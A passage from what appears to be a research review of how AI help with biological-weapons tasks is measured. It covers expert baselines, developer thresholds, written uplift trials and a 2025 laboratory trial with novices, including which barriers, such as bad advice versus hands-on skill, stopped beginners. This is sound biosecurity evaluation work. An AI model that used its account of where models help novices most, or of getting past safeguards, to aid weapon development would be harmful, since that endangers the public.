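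A weakness of the argument is that the experts used to set the threshold may themselves score below it. AI Frontiers objected in 2025 that companies were setting the bar so high that real virologists, who have the skills to cause great harm, might count as "not concerning enough". The Astra card supports this objection. The 78th percentile score among SecureBio's 36 experts was 30.8%, so about 28 of them would have fallen below OpenAI's 31% threshold. Their low scores would not be reassuring if one of them offered to advise a terrorist group.

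A defender of the threshold could reply that those virologists are dangerous largely because they have steady hands, access to a laboratory and years of practice, which the test does not measure and a model with the same score lacks. This is a fair point, but it weakens the comparison with experts. If the score captures so little of what makes a virologist capable, a model's lower score is weak evidence of what the model can contribute. A lower bar, such as the weakest score among people known to have done the work, would be easier to defend. To set it, testers would have to find out which of their experts can do that work, because a degree is not enough to show it.

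Weak elicitation can also produce a low score. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. In their cybersecurity example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws. With better supporting software, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times. They accept that testing could in principle rule out misuse, but only if the testers are better than any attacker at getting results from the model. This is hard to guarantee for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify.

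A high score is just as hard to interpret. In a troubleshooting question, an expert has already noticed that something went wrong and described it in the right terms. Planned Obsolescence points out that a layperson might not know what to ask, and might be unable to act on a good answer. Someone who has never used a pipette can measure tiny volumes wrongly or contaminate the tip by touching a bottle. Hands-on skills like pipetting often take months to learn from experienced scientists. Even published protocols usually need adapting to a particular laboratory, which can take several attempts.

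As in the earlier example of a ten-step task, success also depends on whether the user can try again. Suppose a project runs into five problems and a model diagnoses each one correctly with probability 0.56, about Astra's score on the virology test. If every diagnosis has to be right the first time, the chance of getting through all five is 0.56⁵, or about 5.5%. The chance rises to about 64% if the user can ask three times about each problem, the attempts are independent, and the user can tell which answer worked. The 64% figure is generous, since a model may well repeat its mistake, and a question-and-answer test does not measure how soon a novice would notice the mistake. The 2025 laboratory trial with novices examined this gap directly.

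Planned Obsolescence calls this asymmetry between failing and passing "one-directionality" and notes that developers respond to a pass by writing a harder test. The essay warned that by 2025 or 2026 models might match experts on every available test while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify costly precautions. For virology, the first part of that warning has come true, but the second has proved partly wrong because OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened safeguards without waiting for proof.

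Despite these problems, there is a good case for continuing to run such tests. They are cheap, and testers can give a new model exactly the same questions as an old one. In about a week of access to GPT-5.5, SecureBio ran four knowledge tests and two sets of longer computer-based tasks, while three of its scientists spent about 22 hours questioning the model by hand. Laboratory trials could not keep up with that pace, or with the number of models now on release. If a small model scores far below both experts and students after testers have made a serious effort to get good results from it, that is good evidence that it offers little help. The tests are largely no longer useful for this purpose with the strongest models.

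### What developers should disclose

McCaslin and colleagues devote part of STREAM, their proposed reporting standard, to baselines. A developer who compares a model with people should report:

- how many people took part, their qualifications and how the testers recruited them, including anything likely to bias the sample;
- their scores, with a measure of uncertainty, and any difference between the test they took and the model's test;
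- how much time they had and actually used, what they could look up, and how the testers motivated them.

All of this should appear in the model report itself, even if somebody else collected the human scores. Including it would address most of the problems with ProtocolQA, because a reader who knew the test format, who took the test and which statistic was reported would not confuse 79% with 54%. Reports still omit some of these details. The Astra card, for example, gives the number (19) and qualifications of the scientists behind its ProtocolQA threshold, but not how long they had, what they could consult or how much they were paid.

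Reed and colleagues checked three reports from spring 2025, covering o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that developers often reported different details about the same test. None of the three reports gave an example question, a full account of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. The last omission matters most when a developer is trying to rule out a capability, because a developer that never says what score would have caused concern can explain away any score afterward.

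STREAM does not require a human baseline. A developer may omit one if it would be too expensive, illegal or unsafe to collect, or if it would be uninformative, for example when earlier models are already far ahead of experts. The developer should then explain the omission and offer another way to interpret the score. One option is to show that a more capable model, already in use, scores higher. McCaslin and colleagues warn that this can have a "ratcheting" effect. If each model is accepted because it is only slightly better than the last, the absolute level of capability can become dangerous even though no single step looks large.

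Another option is to ask specialists which score would worry them. OpenAI does this for several newer tests of whether a model could help an expert develop a novel threat. In one, the model predicts how mutations change the activity of a well-studied human protein, and OpenAI checks the predictions against unpublished laboratory measurements. A perfect score is 1. OpenAI set its threshold at 0.60 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and Astra scored 0.40. The company says setting such a threshold is difficult and calls its approach preliminary. Glass's objection to pass marks applies here too, since another panel might well have chosen a different number.

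## Trials of AI help with biology questions and plans

Tests like ProtocolQA measure how well a model answers questions on its own, while uplift trials compare how well similar people do the same tasks with and without the model. In most uplift trials on biological weapons, participants answer questions or write plans.

### How a trial works

Researchers divide participants into a group that uses the AI and a control group that doesn't. If they assign people at random, the groups should be about equally able, so a large difference in scores is probably due to the AI. Alternatively, each person can do some tasks with the AI and some without. This removes differences in ability between the groups, which helps when there are few participants, but people may use what the AI taught them on the tasks they do alone.

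Control participants usually have ordinary internet access, but keeping them from using AI has become difficult because search engines now show AI-written answers above their results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., February 2026), a study by the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, had control participants use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves those answers out.

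Unlike patients in a placebo-controlled drug trial, participants in a chatbot trial know which group they are in, and may try harder or give up sooner because of it. Graders can work without being told who had the AI, but they may be able to guess from the writing. Zhang and colleagues found that answers written with AI were about 38 words longer on average and contained more step-by-step lists. Such differences matter little for multiple-choice questions, but they could bias an expert scoring a plan.

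*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends a third condition, in which the AI does the task alone. Without it, researchers cannot tell whether a participant contributed anything or just passed on the model's answer. The paper also recommends checking that harmless stand-in tasks predict results on other, similar tasks. That would be an improvement, but applying results from a harmless task to a real weapon would still be an extrapolation.

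### The control groups that company policies imply

A developer's biological threshold usually describes whom the model would help and how much. How much it helps depends on what those people would otherwise have used, and developers differ on what that is.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its "High" threshold at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices, defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with what novices could do without the model but with unlimited access to the "tools available in 2021". The matching control group would therefore be people with some technical training and the internet as it was before ChatGPT.

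OpenAI's higher threshold, "Critical", has no comparison group. A model reaches it if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if, once connected to equipment, it completes the whole engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention. The second condition is a pure task standard. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, this threshold and the one below it become the upper two tiers of a three-tier scale. The lowest tier covers models with minimal advantage over "publicly available information or search engines". OpenAI gives no year for those, so this baseline moves as they change, although the same document also contains a fixed baseline.

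Anthropic's threshold for known weapons covers a model that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. *CB Threat Models*, a set of online notes, gives this wording and reports that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed the threshold. The wording in an earlier version of Anthropic's policy was almost identical but also covered nuclear and radiological weapons. Neither version specifies what the help is compared with. The natural control group is people with ordinary internet access, which Anthropic has used in its trials, but a skeptic could equally ask for a comparison with last year's chatbot. Anthropic (2026) also revised its separate threshold for novel weapons in May 2026.

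Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a "critical" level for severe harm and a lower "tracked" level for significant harm. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, both levels concern actors with low to medium resources. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes the risk as "meaningful uplift leading to additional expected harm at a severe scale" and calls estimates of that harm highly uncertain. This wording compares the world with and without the model. When Google decides whether to release a model that has reached one of these levels, it also considers what other public models can do, so people in the implied control group may already have AI.

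In July 2026, Google DeepMind vice president Helen King said the company's models had not reached a critical level (Axios, *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic already treat their strongest models as able to help novices with known weapons. The difference may be due as much to the companies' thresholds as to their models.

### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program in Python. The researchers assigned each of them at random to one condition, usually for a single long task. The eight task sets included the Virology Capabilities Test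 and similar tests on human pathogens and molecular biology. The AI group could consult several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4. All the models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the results probably understate how much current models would help.

Zhang and colleagues report as their main result that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as the controls, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. However, they describe the interval as one for an odds ratio, and they report that accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is only about three and a half times. The figures are consistent if 4.16 is also an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 5% accuracy means odds of 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, which is an accuracy of about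 18%, and the same calculation for the interval gives about 12% to 27%. The effect is large either way, but novices with AI still got more than four in five questions wrong.

The AI group did better on seven of the eight task sets. On the virology test, it scored 28% and the controls 5%. On a programming task that involved breaking a gene into fragments, the AI group scored 78% and the controls 17%. The controls did slightly better on a long virus design exercise, scoring 58% to the AI group's 53%, but the difference could be due to chance. Everyone in that exercise had received the key scientific paper at the start. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of the AI group's advantage, which would mean that much of the models' benefit comes from finding the right source.

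Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. They scored 28% against the experts' 22% on virology and 41% against 31% on human pathogens, but 25% against 33% on molecular biology. On these three tests, the novices had up to an hour and a half per question, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes. The experts could look things up but could not use AI or ask colleagues. The study therefore shows that novices with AI can outscore experts who have much less time, but it does not show that AI makes up for an expert's training.

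Extra time alone cannot explain the novices' success, because the controls had just as long and their scores barely improved as they worked. But experts know where to look and might have gained much more from another hour. Participants recorded a best guess every 30 minutes, so comparing their half-hour guesses with the experts' answers would be fairer. However, an attacker is unlikely to have only half an hour per problem, so the novices' time limit is more realistic for judging danger, and giving the experts longer would be better than giving the novices less.

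The written results also depend on very few people. Two participants from the same group of ten attempted each of 60 virology questions. One of the ten mentioned relying on past laboratory work, although the participants were supposed to be novices. The researchers paid participants by the hour, with no bonus for good answers. They argue that this removed the control group's incentive to cheat by using AI, which seems right, but it also removed a reason to persist with hard questions.

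Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI had no difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. The figure counts participants who did not mention such difficulty in their written comments, and the suggested prompts for those comments did not ask about refusals, so the true share may be lower.

### Developers' planning trials

Vaccaro and colleagues collected the published trials of harmful uplift and expressed most of the results as a ratio, the score with AI divided by the score without it. The table combines their biology figures with results from a later trial that Anthropic reported in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

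| Trial | Task | Participants | Score with AI ÷ score without |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Plan a biological attack | 15 teams | 0.94 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Research questions on creating a biological threat | 50 PhD-level experts and 50 students | 1.15 |
| Anthropic, early 2025 | Plan to acquire a biological weapon | Number not given | 2.1 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Plan to acquire a biological weapon | Number not given | 2.5 (Claude Opus 4), 1.7 (Sonnet 4), 1.5 (3.7 Sonnet) |
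| Anthropic, November 2025 | Plan to reconstruct a virus | PhD-level experts, number not given | 1.97 (Claude Opus 4.5), 1.82 (Opus 4), 1.32 (3.7 Sonnet) |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Plans and protocols for dangerous virology | 33 PhD-level biologists | 1.73 |

The trials by OpenAI and RAND, a policy research institute, are now mainly of historical interest. Both tested models from the GPT-4 era and found no statistically significant effect. Some RAND teams also had trouble with models refusing their requests, whereas OpenAI gave its participants a research version of GPT-4 with fewer safeguards.

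Anthropic's trials from 2025 found larger effects, and Zhang and colleagues say these results contributed to the company's decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. In the 2026 trial, biologists with AI scored 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. The difference was statistically significant, but graders did not consider any plan fully workable.

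Ratios from different trials are hard to compare. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 2.1 in one trial of acquisition plans and 1.5 in another, and only the first result was significant. The model was the same, so the difference must come from the participants, the grading, the exact task or luck. A reader who saw only the 2.1 and the 1.73 from the 2026 trial might conclude that Anthropic's models had become less helpful.

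Most of these trials were also too small to rule out much. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier ones with only 8 to 10 participants. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a trial should have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold increase. By the usual approximation, detecting an increase in success from 2% to 10% with that reliability takes about 220 people in each group, while an increase from 10% to 50% takes about 28. Graded scores require fewer people than pass-or-fail results, but ten is too few for either. When a trial finds no significant difference, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, which checks whether the data can exclude an effect larger than a limit set in advance. A trial with ten people would almost always fail this test, and a developer could then no longer present the lack of a significant difference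 as reassurance.

### What a ratio leaves out

A success rate that rises from 2% to 8% with AI help quadruples, as does one that rises from 20% to 80%. Out of 100 people who try, the first increase adds six successes and the second adds 60, and any one person is likely to succeed only in the second case. The smaller increase can still matter if many people try, so policymakers need to know the success rates with and without AI help and have some idea of the number of attempts.

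The control group's score also limits how high the ratio can go. Controls in Anthropic's 2026 trial scored 0.37 out of 1, so even a perfect score with AI would give a ratio of only 2.7. If only fivefold uplift counts as a concern, no model could reach that threshold in this trial. The same is true of any trial where controls score above 20%, which is most likely with skilled participants.

The ratio becomes infinite when someone in the AI group succeeds and nobody in the control group does. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the highest level of scrutiny, because the AI seems to have enabled something people couldn't do without it. In a small trial, it may happen by chance. If each group has 30 people and a true success rate of 2%, a model that gives no help would be flagged in about 25% of trials.

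A plan that scores twice as high as another may still fail. Anthropic reported in March 2025 that its model helped novices somewhat, but that even their best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice. If one such mistake is enough to ruin a plan, plans that contain one are equally harmless whether they score 30% or 60%, and the next few points might matter more than all the earlier ones. The number of plans in each group without a fatal mistake would therefore be more useful than the average score.

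### When the control group gets better tools

A model's uplift is smaller when measured against a stronger baseline, even though the model is just as dangerous. If 5% of novices complete a harmful task with the tools of 2021, 30% with last year's AI and 40% with a new model, the new model provides eightfold uplift over the 2021 tools but only 1.33-fold uplift over last year's AI.

The effect builds up when developers compare each release with the one before. If every new model raises the success rate by a factor of 1.3, eight releases raise it from 5% to about 41%. McCaslin and colleagues warned about this "ratcheting", which can also happen between companies. Google reasons that if other models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk. Each company in turn may be right about this while their combined risk keeps growing.

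The moving baseline, which compares a new model with current tools, is still the right one for some decisions because it measures what one release changes. If anyone can already download an equally capable model without safeguards, withholding a new one achieves little. However, this comparison cannot show whether the total risk is acceptable or whether all developers should strengthen their safeguards. OpenAI's 2021 baseline is better suited to those questions.

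A fixed baseline is hard to use in practice because researchers can't recreate the conditions of 2021. They can block chatbots and hide AI search summaries, but they can't remove AI-written pages from the web or make participants forget what they learned from chatbots. As these influences grow, control groups that are nominally without AI will score higher, and measured uplift will fall. Researchers could rerun exactly the same task and compare the results with the success rates of control groups from earlier trials. They could also report the AI group's absolute success rate, which does not depend on the controls.

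### Novices or experts

The argument for concentrating on novices is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would make a biological weapon if they could. That is 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among 200,000 biologists with PhDs. If a novice's attempt succeeds once in 10,000 times and an expert's once in five, the expected number of successes is 0.03 for novices and 0.04 for experts. An AI that doubles the experts' success rate adds another 0.04 expected successes, while one that raises the novices' rate to 1% adds almost 3.

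The calculation assumes that willingness to attack is unrelated to training, but past attacks give some reason to doubt this. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in science. US investigators attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a government biodefense researcher. Two cases prove little, but they don't fit well with the idea of an attacker who has no laboratory experience.

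Experts are likely to benefit from AI earlier than novices, because they know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, access to GPT-4 raised experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, so the trial is only weak support. If experts do benefit earlier, a company that waits for novices to succeed will recognise the risk late.

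Ratios hide this pattern because novices start with such low scores. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study raised their score about three and a half times, from 5% to 17%, a gain of 12 points. The biologists in Anthropic's 2026 trial raised theirs only 1.73 times but gained 27 points, and they ended up much closer to a workable plan. The tests were different, so the gains are not strictly comparable, but a ranking by ratio would put the novices first even though they are the less worrying group.

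OpenAI's tiers have a gap for models that help experts make known threats. The middle tier concerns novices making known threats, and the top tier concerns experts making novel ones. The lowest tier includes models that provide minor uplift or lower barriers "to experts", so on a literal reading, a model that greatly helped an expert make a known pathogen would belong there. In practice, such a model would probably also help novices enough to reach the middle tier. OpenAI named help for both beginners and experts as risks when it released ChatGPT Agent, according to *Risky Business*, an analysis from the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

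The people most worth testing may be those between novice and expert, such as a biology graduate who has some laboratory experience but lacks one or two techniques. Company definitions of a novice are closer to this person than the trials' participants are. OpenAI and Anthropic both refer to people with a basic technical background, but most of those who answered the written questions for Zhang and colleagues had no science degree. People with science degrees would probably score higher both with and without AI, so the study may understate the danger from the novices these companies describe while overstating the ratio of their scores with AI to their scores without it.

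Trials with trained people are harder to run, mainly because skill varies so much between, say, a recent graduate and a professor of virology that random groups of ten could easily be unequal. It would help to have each person do one task with AI and a matched task without it, as long as half of them start with the AI.

### The person and the AI as one system

All these trials test a person and a model together. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) call for much wider use of such tests. They argue that benchmarks that pit AI against people encourage developers to build replacements for workers, and that tests of human-AI teams would reward other abilities, such as asking good questions and admitting uncertainty. They cite misuse testing as an example of good practice, and claim that testing the AI alone would "greatly underestimate the risks".

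On written biology questions, however, novices with AI scored lower than the best model working alone. The scores were 25% and 49% on the molecular biology test, and 42% and 61% on LAB-Bench, a set of questions on practical biology research. Novices often made the models' answers worse. Most said they had tried to check those answers, but people without training are poorly equipped to judge which ones to overrule, and participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

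The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, on which novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. This is weak evidence that novices and AI do better together than the model does alone, because it comes from 18 questions with one participant each. A few participants had also found questions from the test online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

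The model's score alone therefore provides a warning that the trial cannot, because it shows roughly what a novice could achieve on a written task by copying the model's answers. Measured uplift could double without any change in the model if people trusted it more, or if they used an agent that did the work without asking them. But trust can be misplaced, since participants with AI who said they were 100% confident were right only about 45% of the time.

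A model cannot replace a person as easily when the work is physical, so the case for testing them together is much stronger. The 2025 laboratory trial did this with novices. Kulveit and colleagues admit that such tests are slow and expensive. They propose screening every model alone, using simulated users for intermediate checks, and saving real participants for models close to release. They warn that today's simulated users probably lack the fatigue, biases and variety of real ones, the traits that made the novices score below the models.

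Vaccaro and colleagues propose cutting costs by fitting a formula that predicts uplift from benchmark scores and running a human trial only when the predicted uplift is high. So far there is too little trial data to fit the formula. Their review lists nine published trials, several without a sample size or a numerical result. Leading models have also already outscored experts on the benchmarks the formula would use.

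## The 2025 laboratory trial with novices

The trials described so far ended with a written answer or plan. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research nonprofit then called Panoplia Laboratories, tested whether AI helps beginners do the laboratory work itself. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that people with AI were no more likely to complete the main tasks than people without it, although those with AI tended to get further before they failed.

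### Participants, groups and tasks

The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. They therefore resembled the novices in OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies more than most of the people who answered written questions for Zhang and colleagues did.

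All participants first took a four-hour course in using AI models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 of them to a group with AI and 76 to a control group with only the internet. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Staff taught them safety rules and gave them goals but no protocols. Participants had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items.

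The AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, including o3, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, for the last two weeks, GPT-5. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The researchers blocked chatbots and AI summaries in search engines for the control group. Nobody in either group could ask other people for help by email, chat or forum post. Participants knew which group they were in, but the scientists who assessed their samples did not.

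The five tasks use low-risk materials to imitate the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks are growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a virus that cannot reproduce on its own. The other two are measuring tiny volumes of liquid, which serves as a warm-up, and measuring RNA. The risk ratio in the table is the AI group's success rate divided by the control group's.

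| Task | Required for success | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | Errors of no more than 5% | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | Cells still healthy after three rounds of growth | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | Two DNA constructs that match the given sequences | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | A set quantity of the virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
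| RNA measurement | An answer within a factor of two of the true value | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

All six intervals include 1, so none of these differences is statistically significant.

### Where AI seemed to help

The clearest benefit was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group. If AI had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large in the AI group's favor about 5.9% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% compared with 62.5%) and statistically significant. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier on average.

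This is fair evidence of a modest benefit, but weaker than the significant result suggests. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which checks only for improvement and reaches significance on weaker evidence than the usual two-sided test. They also tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests, which makes it more likely that a significant result arose by chance.

People with AI also got further through the tasks. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the control group on 21 of them, all but the final step of cloning. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the count as 16 of 17, and 17 is the number of steps in the three core tasks alone.

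The AI group led at 21 of 22 steps, but these leads are not independent evidence that AI helped. Nobody reaches the fifth step of a task without passing the first four, so a group in which more people get started will tend to lead at the later steps too. A statistical model that treats each person's furthest step as a single result put the probability that AI helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, so some benefit is likely. Its practical value is less clear. A half-finished virus is harmless, but someone who gets further in eight weeks may also be more likely to finish in sixteen.

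Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. During the trial, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The AI group averaged 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image, even though a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. Heavier users were not significantly more successful at cell culture, but this doesn't show that skilled use makes no difference, because people who are stuck may ask more questions.

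### Why nine successes leave so much open

The main result depends on nine successes, four among the 77 people with AI and five among the 76 without. If three more people in the AI group had succeeded, the risk ratio would have been 1.38 instead of 0.79. With so few successes, the 95% interval is wide, running from 0.24 to 2.62. AI access could therefore have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or raised it to more than two and a half times the rate without AI.

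The researchers had planned for far more successes. Based on pilot work, they assumed that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, and they chose a sample size that gave a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Their assumption that 53% of the control group would succeed at cell culture was nearly right, but they expected 58.5% to succeed at cloning, and only 18% did. The experts and forecasters they surveyed were also too optimistic. Because success was so rare, the trial had only a 36% chance of producing a significant result if the model doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, which would raise the rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

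Active Site attributes the low rate to the fact that a person's chance of completing all three tasks is the product of the chances for each. That would be exactly true if the tasks were independent, but in this trial they appear not to have been. If cloning and virus production had been unrelated, fewer than two people in the control group would have been expected to complete both (0.184 × 0.118 × 76 ≈ 1.7). Five did, and all five also succeeded at cell culture. The successes came from a small number of unusually capable or persistent beginners, so the result can change if random assignment puts one or two more of them in either group.

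This matters for judging danger because the average novice is unlikely to be the one who succeeds. In cell culture, where there were enough successes to compare individuals, novices who scored one standard deviation higher on a nonverbal reasoning test had about 1.9 times the odds of success, and the AI group had about 1.8 times the odds of the control group. A novice's own ability therefore seems to have mattered roughly as much as having the AI.

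Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to the results of all five tasks together. The model assumes that AI's effects on the different tasks are somewhat similar, so results from tasks with many successes inform the estimates for tasks with few. It also accounts for differences in participants' ability. For a typical task of this kind, it estimates that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies within that interval. For completing the core tasks, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

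The pooled estimate is more informative than the raw comparison of four successes with five, but it deserves less weight than a planned analysis because the researchers chose it after seeing how rare success was. It also assumes that pipetting and virus production are similar enough for results on one to inform the estimate for the other. Its upper limit is probably the most useful part. It makes the fivefold increase that Vaccaro and colleagues gave as an example of a worrying effect look very unlikely for these models and novices, though a doubling remains quite possible.

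### A task standard and a comparison with people

The trial uses both a task-referenced baseline, the required quantity of virus, and a human-referenced one, the comparison with the control group. Without a control group, someone might credit AI for the success of the 5.2% who completed the core tasks, even though about as many people completed them using search engines and videos. The risk ratio alone would not show that beginners sometimes succeed without AI. Luca Righetti of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, was one of the trial's senior authors. He considers the control group's success rate valuable in itself because experts had disagreed about how capable novices are.

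Even the task standard was partly based on human performance. The researchers originally required five times as much virus. After the trial, but before learning which samples came from which group, they lowered the requirement to what their own staff could achieve because they had given participants too little starting material. The change was reasonable and could not have been intended to help either group, but the success rates of 12% and 18% depend on it. A real attacker's requirement would depend on how much virus the attack needed, not on what a competent laboratory worker could make with the same supplies.

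The tasks were also easier than a real project. Participants had a working laboratory and did not have to buy anything. Staff supplied the DNA for the virus task, so a person whose cloning had failed could still produce virus. The three core tasks were therefore not an end-to-end test. Outside the trial, however, a determined person could spend far more than 156 hours on the work and could study in the evenings, which the trial's rules prohibited.

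### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Many readers took the result as evidence that beginners fail because they lack hands-on skill, which a chatbot cannot give them. The cloning task seemed to support this, because most participants who requested materials appeared to know what to do but be unable to do it. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials, and Hong and colleagues judged that 56 of them had chosen correctly. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) went on to make the right DNA.

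Researchers from SecureBio and RAND then reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found that many people counted as correct had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of them right, and had then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, only 33 people used the right pieces, and four of those used an unsuitable method to join them, leaving 29 whose plan could have worked. The table shows the outcomes for the whole AI group.

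| Outcome of the cloning task | People with AI |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used pieces or a method that could not work | 31 |
| Had a workable plan but failed in the laboratory | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 succeeded, or 41%, about twice the original rate of 21%. Seventeen people therefore failed at the bench, rather than the 44 implied by the original rate. The other 27 were already certain to fail before they started joining the DNA.

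This undermines the claim that hands-on skill was the main barrier in cloning, but it doesn't show that the barrier was small, because more than half of those with a workable plan still failed. The 41% rate may also be too high for everyone else, since people who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful or more able in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that nobody can know how the other 31 would have done with a better plan. If they had also succeeded at a 41% rate, about 25 people in the AI group would have completed the task, compared with 14 in the control group. At half that rate, the total would be about 18, and a trial of this size could not reliably detect so small a difference from the control group.

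The reanalysis also changes the explanation for the gap between benchmarks and laboratory results. Choosing the pieces requires only reading DNA sequences on a screen, so a language model should be most useful for this kind of work. But the transcripts showed that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. Part of the trial's disappointing result therefore came from errors in text, which a better model could correct even if the novices' manual skills stayed the same.

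Wrong advice also caused trouble in a much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. In a three-day exercise, ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a protein. According to *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on the study, three of the five people who had OpenAI's o1 succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a result at least that favorable to it would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

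The observations from Los Alamos are more useful than the scores. While preparing the study, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that accepted video and audio. It repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button, which they found very confusing. An experienced technician would have ignored the instruction, but a beginner can't easily tell whether the model is wrong or the button is out of sight.

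### The same advice from newer models

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes that misled participants in 2025. In their comparison, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong method, while a 2026 model got both right. The older models also did much worse when the question was badly written. The improvement on badly written questions may matter more for novices, who often leave out details that an expert would include. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that a new trial could find greater uplift.

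Models that give better advice on one cloning problem may still be unable to plan cloning work reliably. The benchmark *BenchBench-Cloning* (October 2026) requires models to produce complete experimental designs. GPT-6 Astra, the best model tested, scored 30.6% overall and passed 27.0% of the tasks that required a full protocol. Models rarely lacked basic knowledge and could do many of the individual operations, but they often failed to combine them into a workable plan. Some of the failures were due to incomplete documentation rather than errors in the biology.

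These findings are compatible, because the trial's cloning task was simpler than most real ones. Staff supplied the DNA pieces, and participants only had to pick and join them. A model can be good enough for that and still fail to design a whole workflow.

How much a model's mistakes matter depends on whether the user can detect them. Given ten attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved 36 of the 50 protocol tasks at least once, far more than its single-attempt rate would suggest. But *BenchBench-Cloning* warns that a failed plan usually looks complete and well reasoned, and that only someone who already understands the experiment can see what is wrong with it. A novice could not pick the good plan out of the ten by reading them. Laboratory results can sometimes show whether a plan worked. In the 2025 trial, participants could get sequencing results for their DNA constructs within 24 hours, so they could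 quickly find an error and try again. Later stages of a weapons project are unlikely to offer such fast and clear feedback.

### How much protection tacit skill provides

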